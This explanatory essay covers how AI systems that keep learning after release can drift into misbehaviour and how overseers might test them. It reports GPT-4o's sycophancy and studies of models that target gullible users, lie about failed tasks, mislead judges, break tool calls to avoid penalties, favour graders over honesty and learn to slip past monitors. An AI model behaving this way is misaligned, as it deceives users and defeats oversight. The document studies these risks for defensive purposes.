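This went wrong in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

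OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had simply said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post separates the effects of the changes, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed.

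The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well when other users rate it. An independent check would have needed to measure something else, such as whether the model still disagreed with people who were wrong.

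By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights in a separate release, not through continual learning, so releasing frozen versions doesn't prevent the problem if the developer trains them on users' ratings. But using frozen versions made the repair simple, because OpenAI knew which release had caused the problem and still had the previous one.

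The change was probably also easier to notice because it was sudden. If OpenAI had spread it evenly over 60 days, with an update every five hours, each of the 288 updates would have made about 0.35% of the difference. No version would have seemed much worse than the one before, and an A/B test between neighbouring versions would have shown either no difference or a slight preference for the newer one.

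### Training on simulated users

Researchers had produced more extreme behaviour in the laboratory the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, the updated model talked to more simulated users and received new ratings, much as a live product would.

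The conversations covered four kinds of use:

| Situation | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
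| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues had chosen situations where they expected this behaviour, and in their first experiments every simulated user rewarded it, whereas real users of a therapy chatbot would often prefer good advice.

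So the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model still learned to target these users in a version of the experiment that never stated they were gullible.

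Some invented approval rates show why a minority of 2% can matter:

| What the model does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, but encouraging only the 2% raises them by 1.2 points. A developer looking at the average would see a small improvement. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

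Public tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the damage too. When only 2% of the therapy users gave gameable ratings, the model scored the same as it had before training. To catch the damage, a test has to include the cues that the model reacts to, and the developer may not know what they are.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It also improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer might have concluded that it had worked. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and learned instead to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

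The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even though the researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning. Someone reading it for signs of bad intentions would therefore rarely have found any.

These experiments used simulated users, so they can't establish how often this would happen with real ones, and the largest model tested had 27 billion weights. The targeting result is still important for live learning because users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and stored memory can add months of detail. A model trained on paid raters usually has no information about the individual who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

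### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with real people that tested whether the standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better or merely more convincing. In RLHF, a developer usually trains a second model to predict people's judgements and uses its predictions as the reward.

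The researchers used two small models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 computing or engineering students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The students could write tests and run the programs. Both groups judged outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after RLHF training, and earned more for correct judgements.

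| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the second reading experiment, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

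The trained reading model invented evidence or quoted selectively, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote partly wrong programs that passed all the students' tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

The programming reward made this outcome fairly likely. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Training on that reward does little to teach a model to handle difficult cases. But Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate real reviewers, and it matched the students' judgements about as well as the students matched one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Reviewers with more time would probably have found more of the errors, but they might not take that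 time for an AI that handles hundreds of small tasks a day.

The researchers also could not detect the misleading outputs by examining the model's internal activity. The method they used had identified deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly in earlier work, but here it did no better than chance.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor found two similar problems in Composer. Composer must issue correctly formatted commands, called tool calls, to read files or run programs. At first, Cursor excluded every conversation with an invalid tool call from the training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

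Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1, and that a discarded attempt effectively earns 0. If q is the chance of success, an honest attempt earns

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward whenever q is below one half. Cursor's Tab model learned to withhold poor suggestions through the same kind of reward calculation, but Cursor intended that behavior. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures.

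The second problem was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. The reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking and make the edit, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

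Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since any step from collecting the data to calculating the reward may have a flaw the model can exploit. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users with work to do will object, so in their view each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw to fix.

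This is a good argument for problems like these two, because a user whose agent keeps failing or asking needless questions will notice and may switch to another product. But Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring, rather than complaints, revealed the clarifying questions.

The argument is much weaker when users can't tell that anything is wrong. Wen's student judges got nearly half of their judgements wrong, even though they were looking for errors, could run the programs and had ten minutes for each. A Cursor user with a deadline may look at an edit for ten seconds. If the edit has a security hole but stays in place, it still counts as a success. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model by definition, provided the reward truly captures what users want. But a reward based on reactions within the hour can't capture what users would want if they knew about the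 security hole.

Cursor could, for example, wait a month and then check whether an edit had caused a bug. That would expose more hidden failures but lose most of the speed that makes live training attractive.

Sometimes users know what the system is doing and approve because it deceives someone else. The student in the OpenClaw-RL experiment wanted homework without obvious signs of AI. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses this as an example of bad incentives in deployment, and compares them with those in jobs where hourly workers become less honest about their time and sales staff get better at manipulating customers. An agent that learns from closed deals would have similar incentives, and its employer might approve of the results.

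### Models that follow the grader

The models discussed so far didn't need beliefs about where their rewards came from. A more capable model may form beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its work, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

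A model that keeps its promises because the grader rewards honesty behaves just like one that keeps them because its developers want honesty. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and the developers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

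The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. Training on the documents also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test.

Both copies then had to promise a supervisor that they would not use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task that they couldn't finish without it. If R₁ is the rate of broken promises in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the researchers' measure is

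Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

They applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader wants the task done | Promises broken if the grader wants honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it inferred the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

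For a more neutral comparison, Højmark and colleagues used conflicts over coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift towards the grader was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. The method also failed one of its own checks, in which a model that the researchers had trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

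The released o3 had safety training and is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence about any current product. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find it, which is some evidence that the effect is not general. The effect may require a more capable model or much more training, but nobody has shown which.

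More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, according to *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model. If a model gets 1,000 updates from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced only about 10 times, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced all 1,000 times.

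In the toy model, sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it started out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces van der Weij and colleagues' mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one.

Live use is one of the most varied training environments, because every customer has different files, habits and requests. Reward-seeking can work across many environments, but so can doing the job well, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work. The two strategies lead to different behaviour when a bad answer gets a good rating. Developers can try to remove such cases from a simulated environment before training, but in live use new ones keep appearing. For a model that learns from users, reward-seeking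 would mean trying to get them to click "accept", whether or not the work helps them.

Training also keeps selecting motives for as long as the model learns. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks what happens to predictions about an AI's motives if it keeps learning after release. The reply is that each prediction would have to specify the point in deployment it applies to. If the weights are frozen, training stops selecting motives at release, but a bad motive that survived until then remains.

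### What a frozen model can already do

A frozen model can still mislead its overseers, even though it learns nothing from them after release. Wen and colleagues' models had finished training before the judges saw their answers, yet they misled the judges more often than the versions from before RLHF did.

Overseers also invite persuasion as part of their work. When a coding agent proposes a change, the reviewer asks why it is right, and the agent argues for accepting it. The reviewer has less reason to be on guard than someone in a political debate, because explaining the change is part of the agent's job.

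The kind of persuasion a system would learn after release depends on its reward. Ordinary ratings show whether someone accepted the system's work, but not whether it changed their mind about taxes, so training on them has no direct tendency to improve political persuasion. A system that kept learning from ratings would be most likely to get better at persuading people to accept its work, which is the kind of persuasion that matters for oversight. It could also learn which arguments work on a particular reviewer. A company that rewarded sales, donations or votes could train other kinds of persuasion too.

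Nobody has measured how large the gain would be for a frontier model in live use. Wen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what approval training can do to small models, but today's models have had extensive training on human preferences before release. Further training on live users might add little to their general ability to convince people and more to their knowledge of particular people.

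### Can overseers learn too?

Many overseers are now AI models, which developers can also train. In a comment on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a reader hopes that a system and its overseer could adapt to each other, so that the overseer stops rewarding a trick once the system starts to exploit it.

There is encouraging evidence that training can make a weaker overseer more effective. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted. Its audit quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms.

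Rosu and Wang's first two attempts failed, though, because the auditor learned to win its judge's approval by making up alarming findings or reporting conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having the judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they kept false alarms low by including models with nothing to find.

Letting a system learn from its overseer also carries a risk if the overseer doesn't improve. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that learns from a monitor's scores is effectively training to get past the monitor. Imagine 1,000 harmful actions, of which 900 are obvious and 100 subtle. The monitor catches 99% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, and each round of training reduces each kind by half its catch rate:

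| | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harmful actions | 900 | 1 |
| Subtle harmful actions | 100 | 35 |
| Share the monitor catches | 91% | 22% |
| Harmful actions it misses | 89 | 28 |

In this example, training on the monitor's scores makes the system safer but leaves the monitor almost useless as a warning. The example also assumes that the system doesn't replace obvious harm with subtle harm. The system in Williams and colleagues' booking task did make that switch, and if this happens enough, more harm could go undetected than before. The post therefore recommends keeping a trusted monitor separate from the system it watches.

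Fast learning could also correct bad behaviour quickly. The post suggests retraining an agent as soon as someone sees it misbehave in a new situation, or giving it a little training in good character every day before it goes back to work. That might have stopped GPT-4o's flattery early, if someone had recognised it as a fault. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it what graders check for.

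An adapting overseer also needs reliable feedback. Rosu and Wang could tell the auditor's judge what was wrong with each model because they had planted the fault. When an overseer approves a flawed piece of real work, it may not learn of the flaw for months, even though the system can receive its reward within the hour.

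## How can overseers test a system that keeps changing?

A test report applies only to the version the testers examined. If a model's weights change every five hours, a two-week evaluation of the release-day version is 67 updates out of date by the time the report is ready.

The value of an old report depends on how the effects of the updates add up. Suppose each update changes the share of harmful requests the model fulfils by 0.1 percentage points. If the changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total after 67 updates is 0.1 × √67, or about 0.8 points. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 6.7 points. Training on users' reactions makes the changes more likely to go in the same direction, because the same users keep rewarding the same things.

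The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay recommends that evaluation reports state how long they stay valid. If readers can tolerate a change of 3 points, the report in this example stays valid in the worst case for 30 updates, or about six days. If the changes are random, it typically stays valid for 900 updates, or about six months. Testers would need to know which case applies, and they can't determine that from a single test.

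The essay's imaginary CodeBot illustrates how learning after release can make test results outdated. Before release, CodeBot has only a limited ability to exploit known security holes. It then learns from security researchers who discuss such holes in their legitimate work and becomes much better at exploiting them, although nobody meant to teach it. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously than other questions. Repeating the test would then reveal little about how it responds to ordinary users.

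More frequent testing can make this worse. Chan warns that a model may adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, especially if it learns from the test conversations. A developer can avoid that by testing a copy of the model and then discarding it. Outside testers who use the ordinary service have to tell the developer which conversations are theirs so it can exclude them from the training data, but they then lose the advantage of testing unannounced.

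Learning after release also changes the order of a developer's work. Developers of frozen models do much of their safety training late, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge, then test and freeze the model so that no later training can undo the result. In a system that keeps learning, every update comes after the safety training and changes the same weights that produce the system's refusals. Repeating the full safety training after each update isn't practical, because it uses a kind of reinforcement learning that Chan describes as a massive and expensive part of building a model.

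### How harmless training weakens refusals

Further training can damage a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that people could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on common, harmless data, and that malicious data did more damage. In a more recent example from Chan, Jack Morris trained OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a base model, which continues a text without acting as an assistant.

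In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured the damage and tested ways to prevent it. They first used 10,000 examples to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, on classifying film reviews or on programming. In some runs, they replaced a tenth of the new data with harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled afterwards, averaged over three public test sets.

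| New training | Harmless data | Harmless data, with replay | 10% harmful data | 10% harmful data, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 78.3% | 5.9% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 86.9% | 1.7% |

The best remedy was a form of replay. Alssum and colleagues saved a few hundred harmful requests, together with the scores z that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the new training, they minimised

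L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

where f_θ(x) stands for the current model's scores on a saved request x, and λ sets how strongly the training holds them to the old values. The saved requests amounted to only 5% of the new data. Even 50 of them, or 1%, kept the rate at 3.5% after the mathematics training with harmful data.

This protection had side effects. The model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 24.8% to 22.0% with harmless data. After training with harmful data, the protected model refused 14.4% of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected one. Users of a live product would probably complain about those refusals, and learning from the complaints would push the system toward undoing the protection.

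Alssum and colleagues studied only one round of new training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, came a little closer to continual learning by teaching models four subjects in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. They looked for the training examples that did the most damage. For an example with input x and desired output y, they calculated

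G = ‖∇_θ L(x, y; θ)‖

which measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights. Examples with a large G weakened refusals the most. Many of them wanted a very short answer from a model that had learned to write long ones. Bach and colleagues therefore trained only on the fifth of the examples whose G was closest to the median.

| Model | All examples | A random fifth | The selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
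| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

These figures are again the shares of harmful requests fulfilled, averaged over the four stages. Before the new training, the first two models fulfilled only 2.1% and 3.2%, so even training on the selected examples did considerable damage. The results for the random fifth show that training on less data accounted for about 20% of the benefit in the first model and nearly half in the other two. The method needs 51% more computing. It might also work badly for live learning, because a correction that differs sharply from the model's usual behaviour has a large G but may be what the user wants the model to learn.

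Refusals are only one part of safe behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four models with up to 8 billion weights on 15 measures, including truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction. They trained each model on mathematics or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it when software confirms that its answer is correct.

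Supervised fine-tuning changed the measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted clearly under supervised fine-tuning but only 3 under reinforcement learning. About half of the changes under supervised fine-tuning were improvements, so an overall safety score could have stayed the same while truthfulness, for example, fell.

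The smaller figure is somewhat reassuring because Cursor also uses reinforcement learning. But Elcock and colleagues rewarded correct answers, while models in live products are often rewarded for whatever users accept. None of these experiments involved real users or ran for hundreds of updates. They show that harmless data can erode safety training and that the extent depends heavily on the training method, but they don't measure how fast this would happen in a live product.

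### When narrow training has broad effects

Training on one narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the experiment's control models, which were trained either on secure code or on insecure code requested for educational purposes, didn't show it.

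The effect is relevant to coding assistants that learn from accepted edits, since some of those edits contain security holes that the user missed. Nobody has shown that accidental holes mixed into mostly good code would have the same result.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers also produced the effect, but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. Response length mostly explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A tester who examined such a model during a recovery would get a misleadingly good result.

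Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. In their experiments, emergent misalignment appeared late, when the model had almost finished learning its task. Stopping training early prevented it and kept an average of 93% of the model's performance on the task. In a medical version, however, it avoided a related fault, untruthfulness, in only 67% of cases. A model that keeps learning after release also has no obvious stopping point. Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would prevent the more ordinary drift they measured, because much of it had occurred by the time the model learned the task.

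Testers therefore have to look beyond the subjects a system has been learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a harmless case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it talk about goblins more often, a change that few test suites would have checked for.

### Testing where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update. They propose testing its trajectory, the path its behaviour takes as it learns. Evaluators would first map the kinds of behaviour the system could develop, then forecast how a particular deployed copy's behaviour would change.

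The mapping would take place in a sandbox, a closed environment where the system can learn without affecting real users. For CodeBot, it could work like this:

1. Evaluators make many identical copies of CodeBot and leave their ability to learn switched on.
2. One group of copies works with simulated beginners, another with simulated security professionals, and a third with attackers who try to weaken its refusals. Some copies choose their own tasks.
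3. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it, just as it would after release.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, test each copy's abilities and refusals, and switch learning on again.
5. The evaluators use the results to train a separate program, called a predictive monitor, which takes a copy's current state and its expected experiences and forecasts its later test results.

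After release, the monitor would forecast the behaviour of real copies, with a confidence estimate for each forecast. If it predicted that a copy would soon start helping with malware, the developer could pause learning before that happened. The monitor might also detect a series of requests that looked like an attempt to steer the system. Filters that check only individual outputs would probably react later, and some of their settings would go out of date as the system changed.

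This is still a proposal, though Pacchiardi and colleagues point to a small precedent in which Bigelow and colleagues predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence accumulated in its context window. The method would be much easier to apply to systems that learn by writing notes than to systems that change their weights. If a system like Cursor's trained on 2 billion tokens per update, simulating one 60-day trajectory of 288 updates would take 576 billion tokens of realistic interactions. The simulation would also have to run faster than the real system for its results to arrive in time.

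Even an unlimited budget might not be enough if small differences grow quickly. Let d₀ be the initial difference between a sandbox copy and a real one. In a chaotic system, the difference after t updates is roughly

dₜ ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ is positive and sets the speed of growth. If ε is the largest difference that still allows a useful forecast, the forecast fails after

T = (1/λ) · ln(ε/d₀)

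For example, if differences double every ten updates and d₀ is a hundredth of ε, the forecast lasts 66 updates, or about two weeks at five hours per update. Matching the sandbox to the real system ten times more precisely would add only about a week, and weather forecasters face the same problem.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. For example, users who usually get a refusal might stop asking for dangerous things, while users who often get what they want push harder. A model that initially refuses 95% of dangerous requests may then return to that rate after any small disturbance. But if a determined group pushed the rate below 50%, other users' demands might lower it to 5%, where it would stay after the group had left. Testers would see no sign of this second end state if refusals never fell below 80% in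 their sandbox.

Evaluators can show that either problem exists by finding one example, but finding none doesn't rule it out. If 300 sandbox copies all remain safe, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures among a million private learners. Even this estimate assumes that the simulated users were realistic.

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how common these obstacles are in real systems. They want evaluators to start with today's memory features and developers to choose learning methods that make forecasting easier. For example, a contractive update rule makes copies that start out slightly different become more alike as they learn from the same data. They acknowledge that adopting such methods would be voluntary and that market pressure won't persuade every developer to do so.

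### Releasing only tested checkpoints

A developer can avoid some of the forecasting by letting a model learn internally and giving customers only checkpoints that have passed a full evaluation. If each evaluation takes two weeks and the next starts as soon as it ends, a checkpoint is two weeks old when customers receive it and four weeks old when it is replaced. On average, customers wait three weeks to benefit from what the model has learned. That delay is acceptable for many jobs, particularly if the system can also take notes.

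The larger drawback may be that the system learns less effectively. Cursor's method works best when users respond to the same version that the next update will change, but under this arrangement they would respond to a version 67 to 134 updates behind the one being changed. The developer would have to either correct for the difference or collect feedback for two weeks and make one larger update.

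Attackers get a fixed target for two weeks at a time, and many of their exploits will probably still work after the next release. But overseers can search each checkpoint for exploits before attackers see it. They can also catch gradual changes, such as growing flattery, if they compare each checkpoint with a much older one. These tests would probably miss a hidden backdoor.

Cursor instead relies on automated tests that fit into its five-hour cycle. With 1,750 updates a year, even a good test will make some mistakes. If one update in 100 is harmful and the test misses a tenth of those, about two harmful updates will reach customers each year. If the test also wrongly rejects 1% of good updates, it will hold up about 17 of them, which does little harm. A sensible compromise is to test every version automatically and evaluate one version fully every few weeks, partly to find out what the automated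 tests have missed.

The automated tests must also remain valid as the world changes, since the correct answer to a question may change too. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and by night, even if the law has changed since the last test. Testers could similarly give a chatbot the same request from users with different backgrounds. If testers had thought to vary the right details, this might have revealed that the model Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful encouragement only to gullible users.

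### Limits on drift

Another arrangement limits how far the system can move from the version that evaluators tested. Customers can use every update until the system passes that limit, and then the developer stops the system's learning and orders a new evaluation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay calls these limits drift bounds. They would be a technical counterpart to the planned changes that European and American regulators already allow.

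A developer can also build a limit into the training. Suppose that each update first reduces the distance from the tested weights by 1% and then moves the weights by at most δ. If dₙ is the distance after n updates,

dₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.99 · dₙ + δ

so the distance can never exceed 100δ, however long the system runs. Without the 1% pull, it could reach 1,750δ in a year. If the new data push the weights in the same way wherever they start, this rule is also contractive, which makes the system easier to forecast.

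Elcock and colleagues tested a similar method on the model's outputs. During supervised fine-tuning, they added a penalty that grew as the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the original model's. In two models, the strongest penalty reduced the average drift from 4.68 points to 2.29. It also removed some improvements, because the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike.

Choosing a safe limit is harder than enforcing one. Bach and colleagues draw on research that found a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights where its refusals hold up. At the edge of this region, the refusals collapse suddenly. A system could therefore pass many tests as it approached the edge, then fail after one more small update. The limit should leave a wide margin, though this reduces how much the system can learn.

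Signals inside the model might give an earlier warning. The Oxford Martin essay compares behavioural testing to a driving test and discusses whether overseers could check the brakes directly, by confirming after each batch of updates that the mechanism behind refusals is still intact. According to the essay, the tools for this don't exist yet.

Elcock and colleagues made a modest start with seven traits. For each, they measured the distance between the model's average internal activity on examples that showed the trait and its average on examples that didn't. Changes in this distance tracked changes in behaviour fairly well, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 in size. For some traits, such as flattery, the relationship ran in the opposite direction, so overseers would have to calibrate the measure for each trait. They would also have to know in advance which traits to look for.

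Drift limits work best against slow manipulation. If users' ratings gradually made a model more flattering, the total change would eventually cross the limit, as long as the developer measured flattery. A backdoor hardly changes ordinary behaviour, so it could stay well within the limit.

If a tight limit keeps a system close to the tested version, most of that version's exploits probably still work, so attackers searching for exploits face something almost as predictable as a frozen model. Overseers' findings also stay valid for longer, but closing a serious exploit may require a larger change than the limit allows. The developer then has to pay for a new evaluation or use a filter in the meantime.

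### A fixed core with a small learning part

Some researchers would prefer to protect the safety training itself. Chan borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described a person's beliefs as a web in which new experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but rarely changes those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. Chan asks whether a neural network could have a similarly stable centre that held its values. The Oxford Martin essay similarly proposes "stable" components for safety and "plastic" ones for learning.

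The closest thing available now is a frozen model with a LoRA adapter, as in the CLaaS prototype, but this is much weaker protection than it sounds. Alssum et al. and Bach et al. both used adapters for their new training, and the models still lost many of their refusals. The original weights were intact, but the adapter changed how the whole system behaved.

Making the adapter smaller doesn't solve the problem. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, even a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, can produce emergent misalignment. A typical layer contains a grid of weights, perhaps 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter changes the whole grid using just two lists of 4,096 numbers.

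A fixed core still helps overseers find and repair faults. They can run the same test with and without the adapter and attribute any difference to what the system has learned. If the adapter turns out to be harmful, removing it restores the tested model exactly. However, the adapter may not have enough capacity for everything the system needs to learn, and it can also forget what it learned earlier.

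A fixed core helps attackers because an exploit that depends on it may work against every customer's copy, whatever each adapter has learned. If the core is downloadable, attackers can also practise on it privately for as long as they like. However, separate adapters keep one customer's bad data out of other customers' systems.

A safety filter outside the model is a more reliable fixed part, because the model's learning can't change it. Chan suggests classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which can work about as well as separate language models while using a fraction of the compute. But a classifier trained on last month's internal activity may misread this month's, so developers would have to keep checking it. Filters that read only text avoid this problem and suit abuses that look the same however much the model has learned, such as toxic language.

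### Readable notes, logs and rollback

A system that stores what it learns in written notes avoids many of these difficulties. Its weights stay frozen, so an evaluation of the model remains valid, but only for the notes used in the test. Evaluators should therefore test the model with realistic notes as well as empty ones. Attackers can keep searching the same weights for exploits, as they can with any frozen model.

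The notes help most against manipulation, because a reviewer can see if an assistant has saved, for example, an instruction to send invoices to a stranger. But if a company has 1,000 assistants that each write 10,000 tokens of notes a day, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time employees. Another model would have to do most of the reading and pass suspicious notes to people. That model could miss instructions that seem harmless on their own, and attackers could practise getting past it.

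For systems that change their weights, an update log is a partial substitute. The Oxford Martin essay proposes that developers record what a model learned after release, so that investigators can tell whether an incident came from the original training or from later learning. A useful log would list the data and settings used for each update, the accounts that supplied the data, and the test results from before and after the update.

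If the developer has also kept the checkpoints, investigators can find the update that introduced a fault without testing every version. They test the middle checkpoint, then repeat the process in the earlier half if it has the fault or in the later half if it doesn't. Eleven tests are enough to search a year's 1,750 checkpoints. This works when the fault appeared at one point and remained, and when the investigators know how to trigger it. A gradual change needs a different approach, because no single update caused it.

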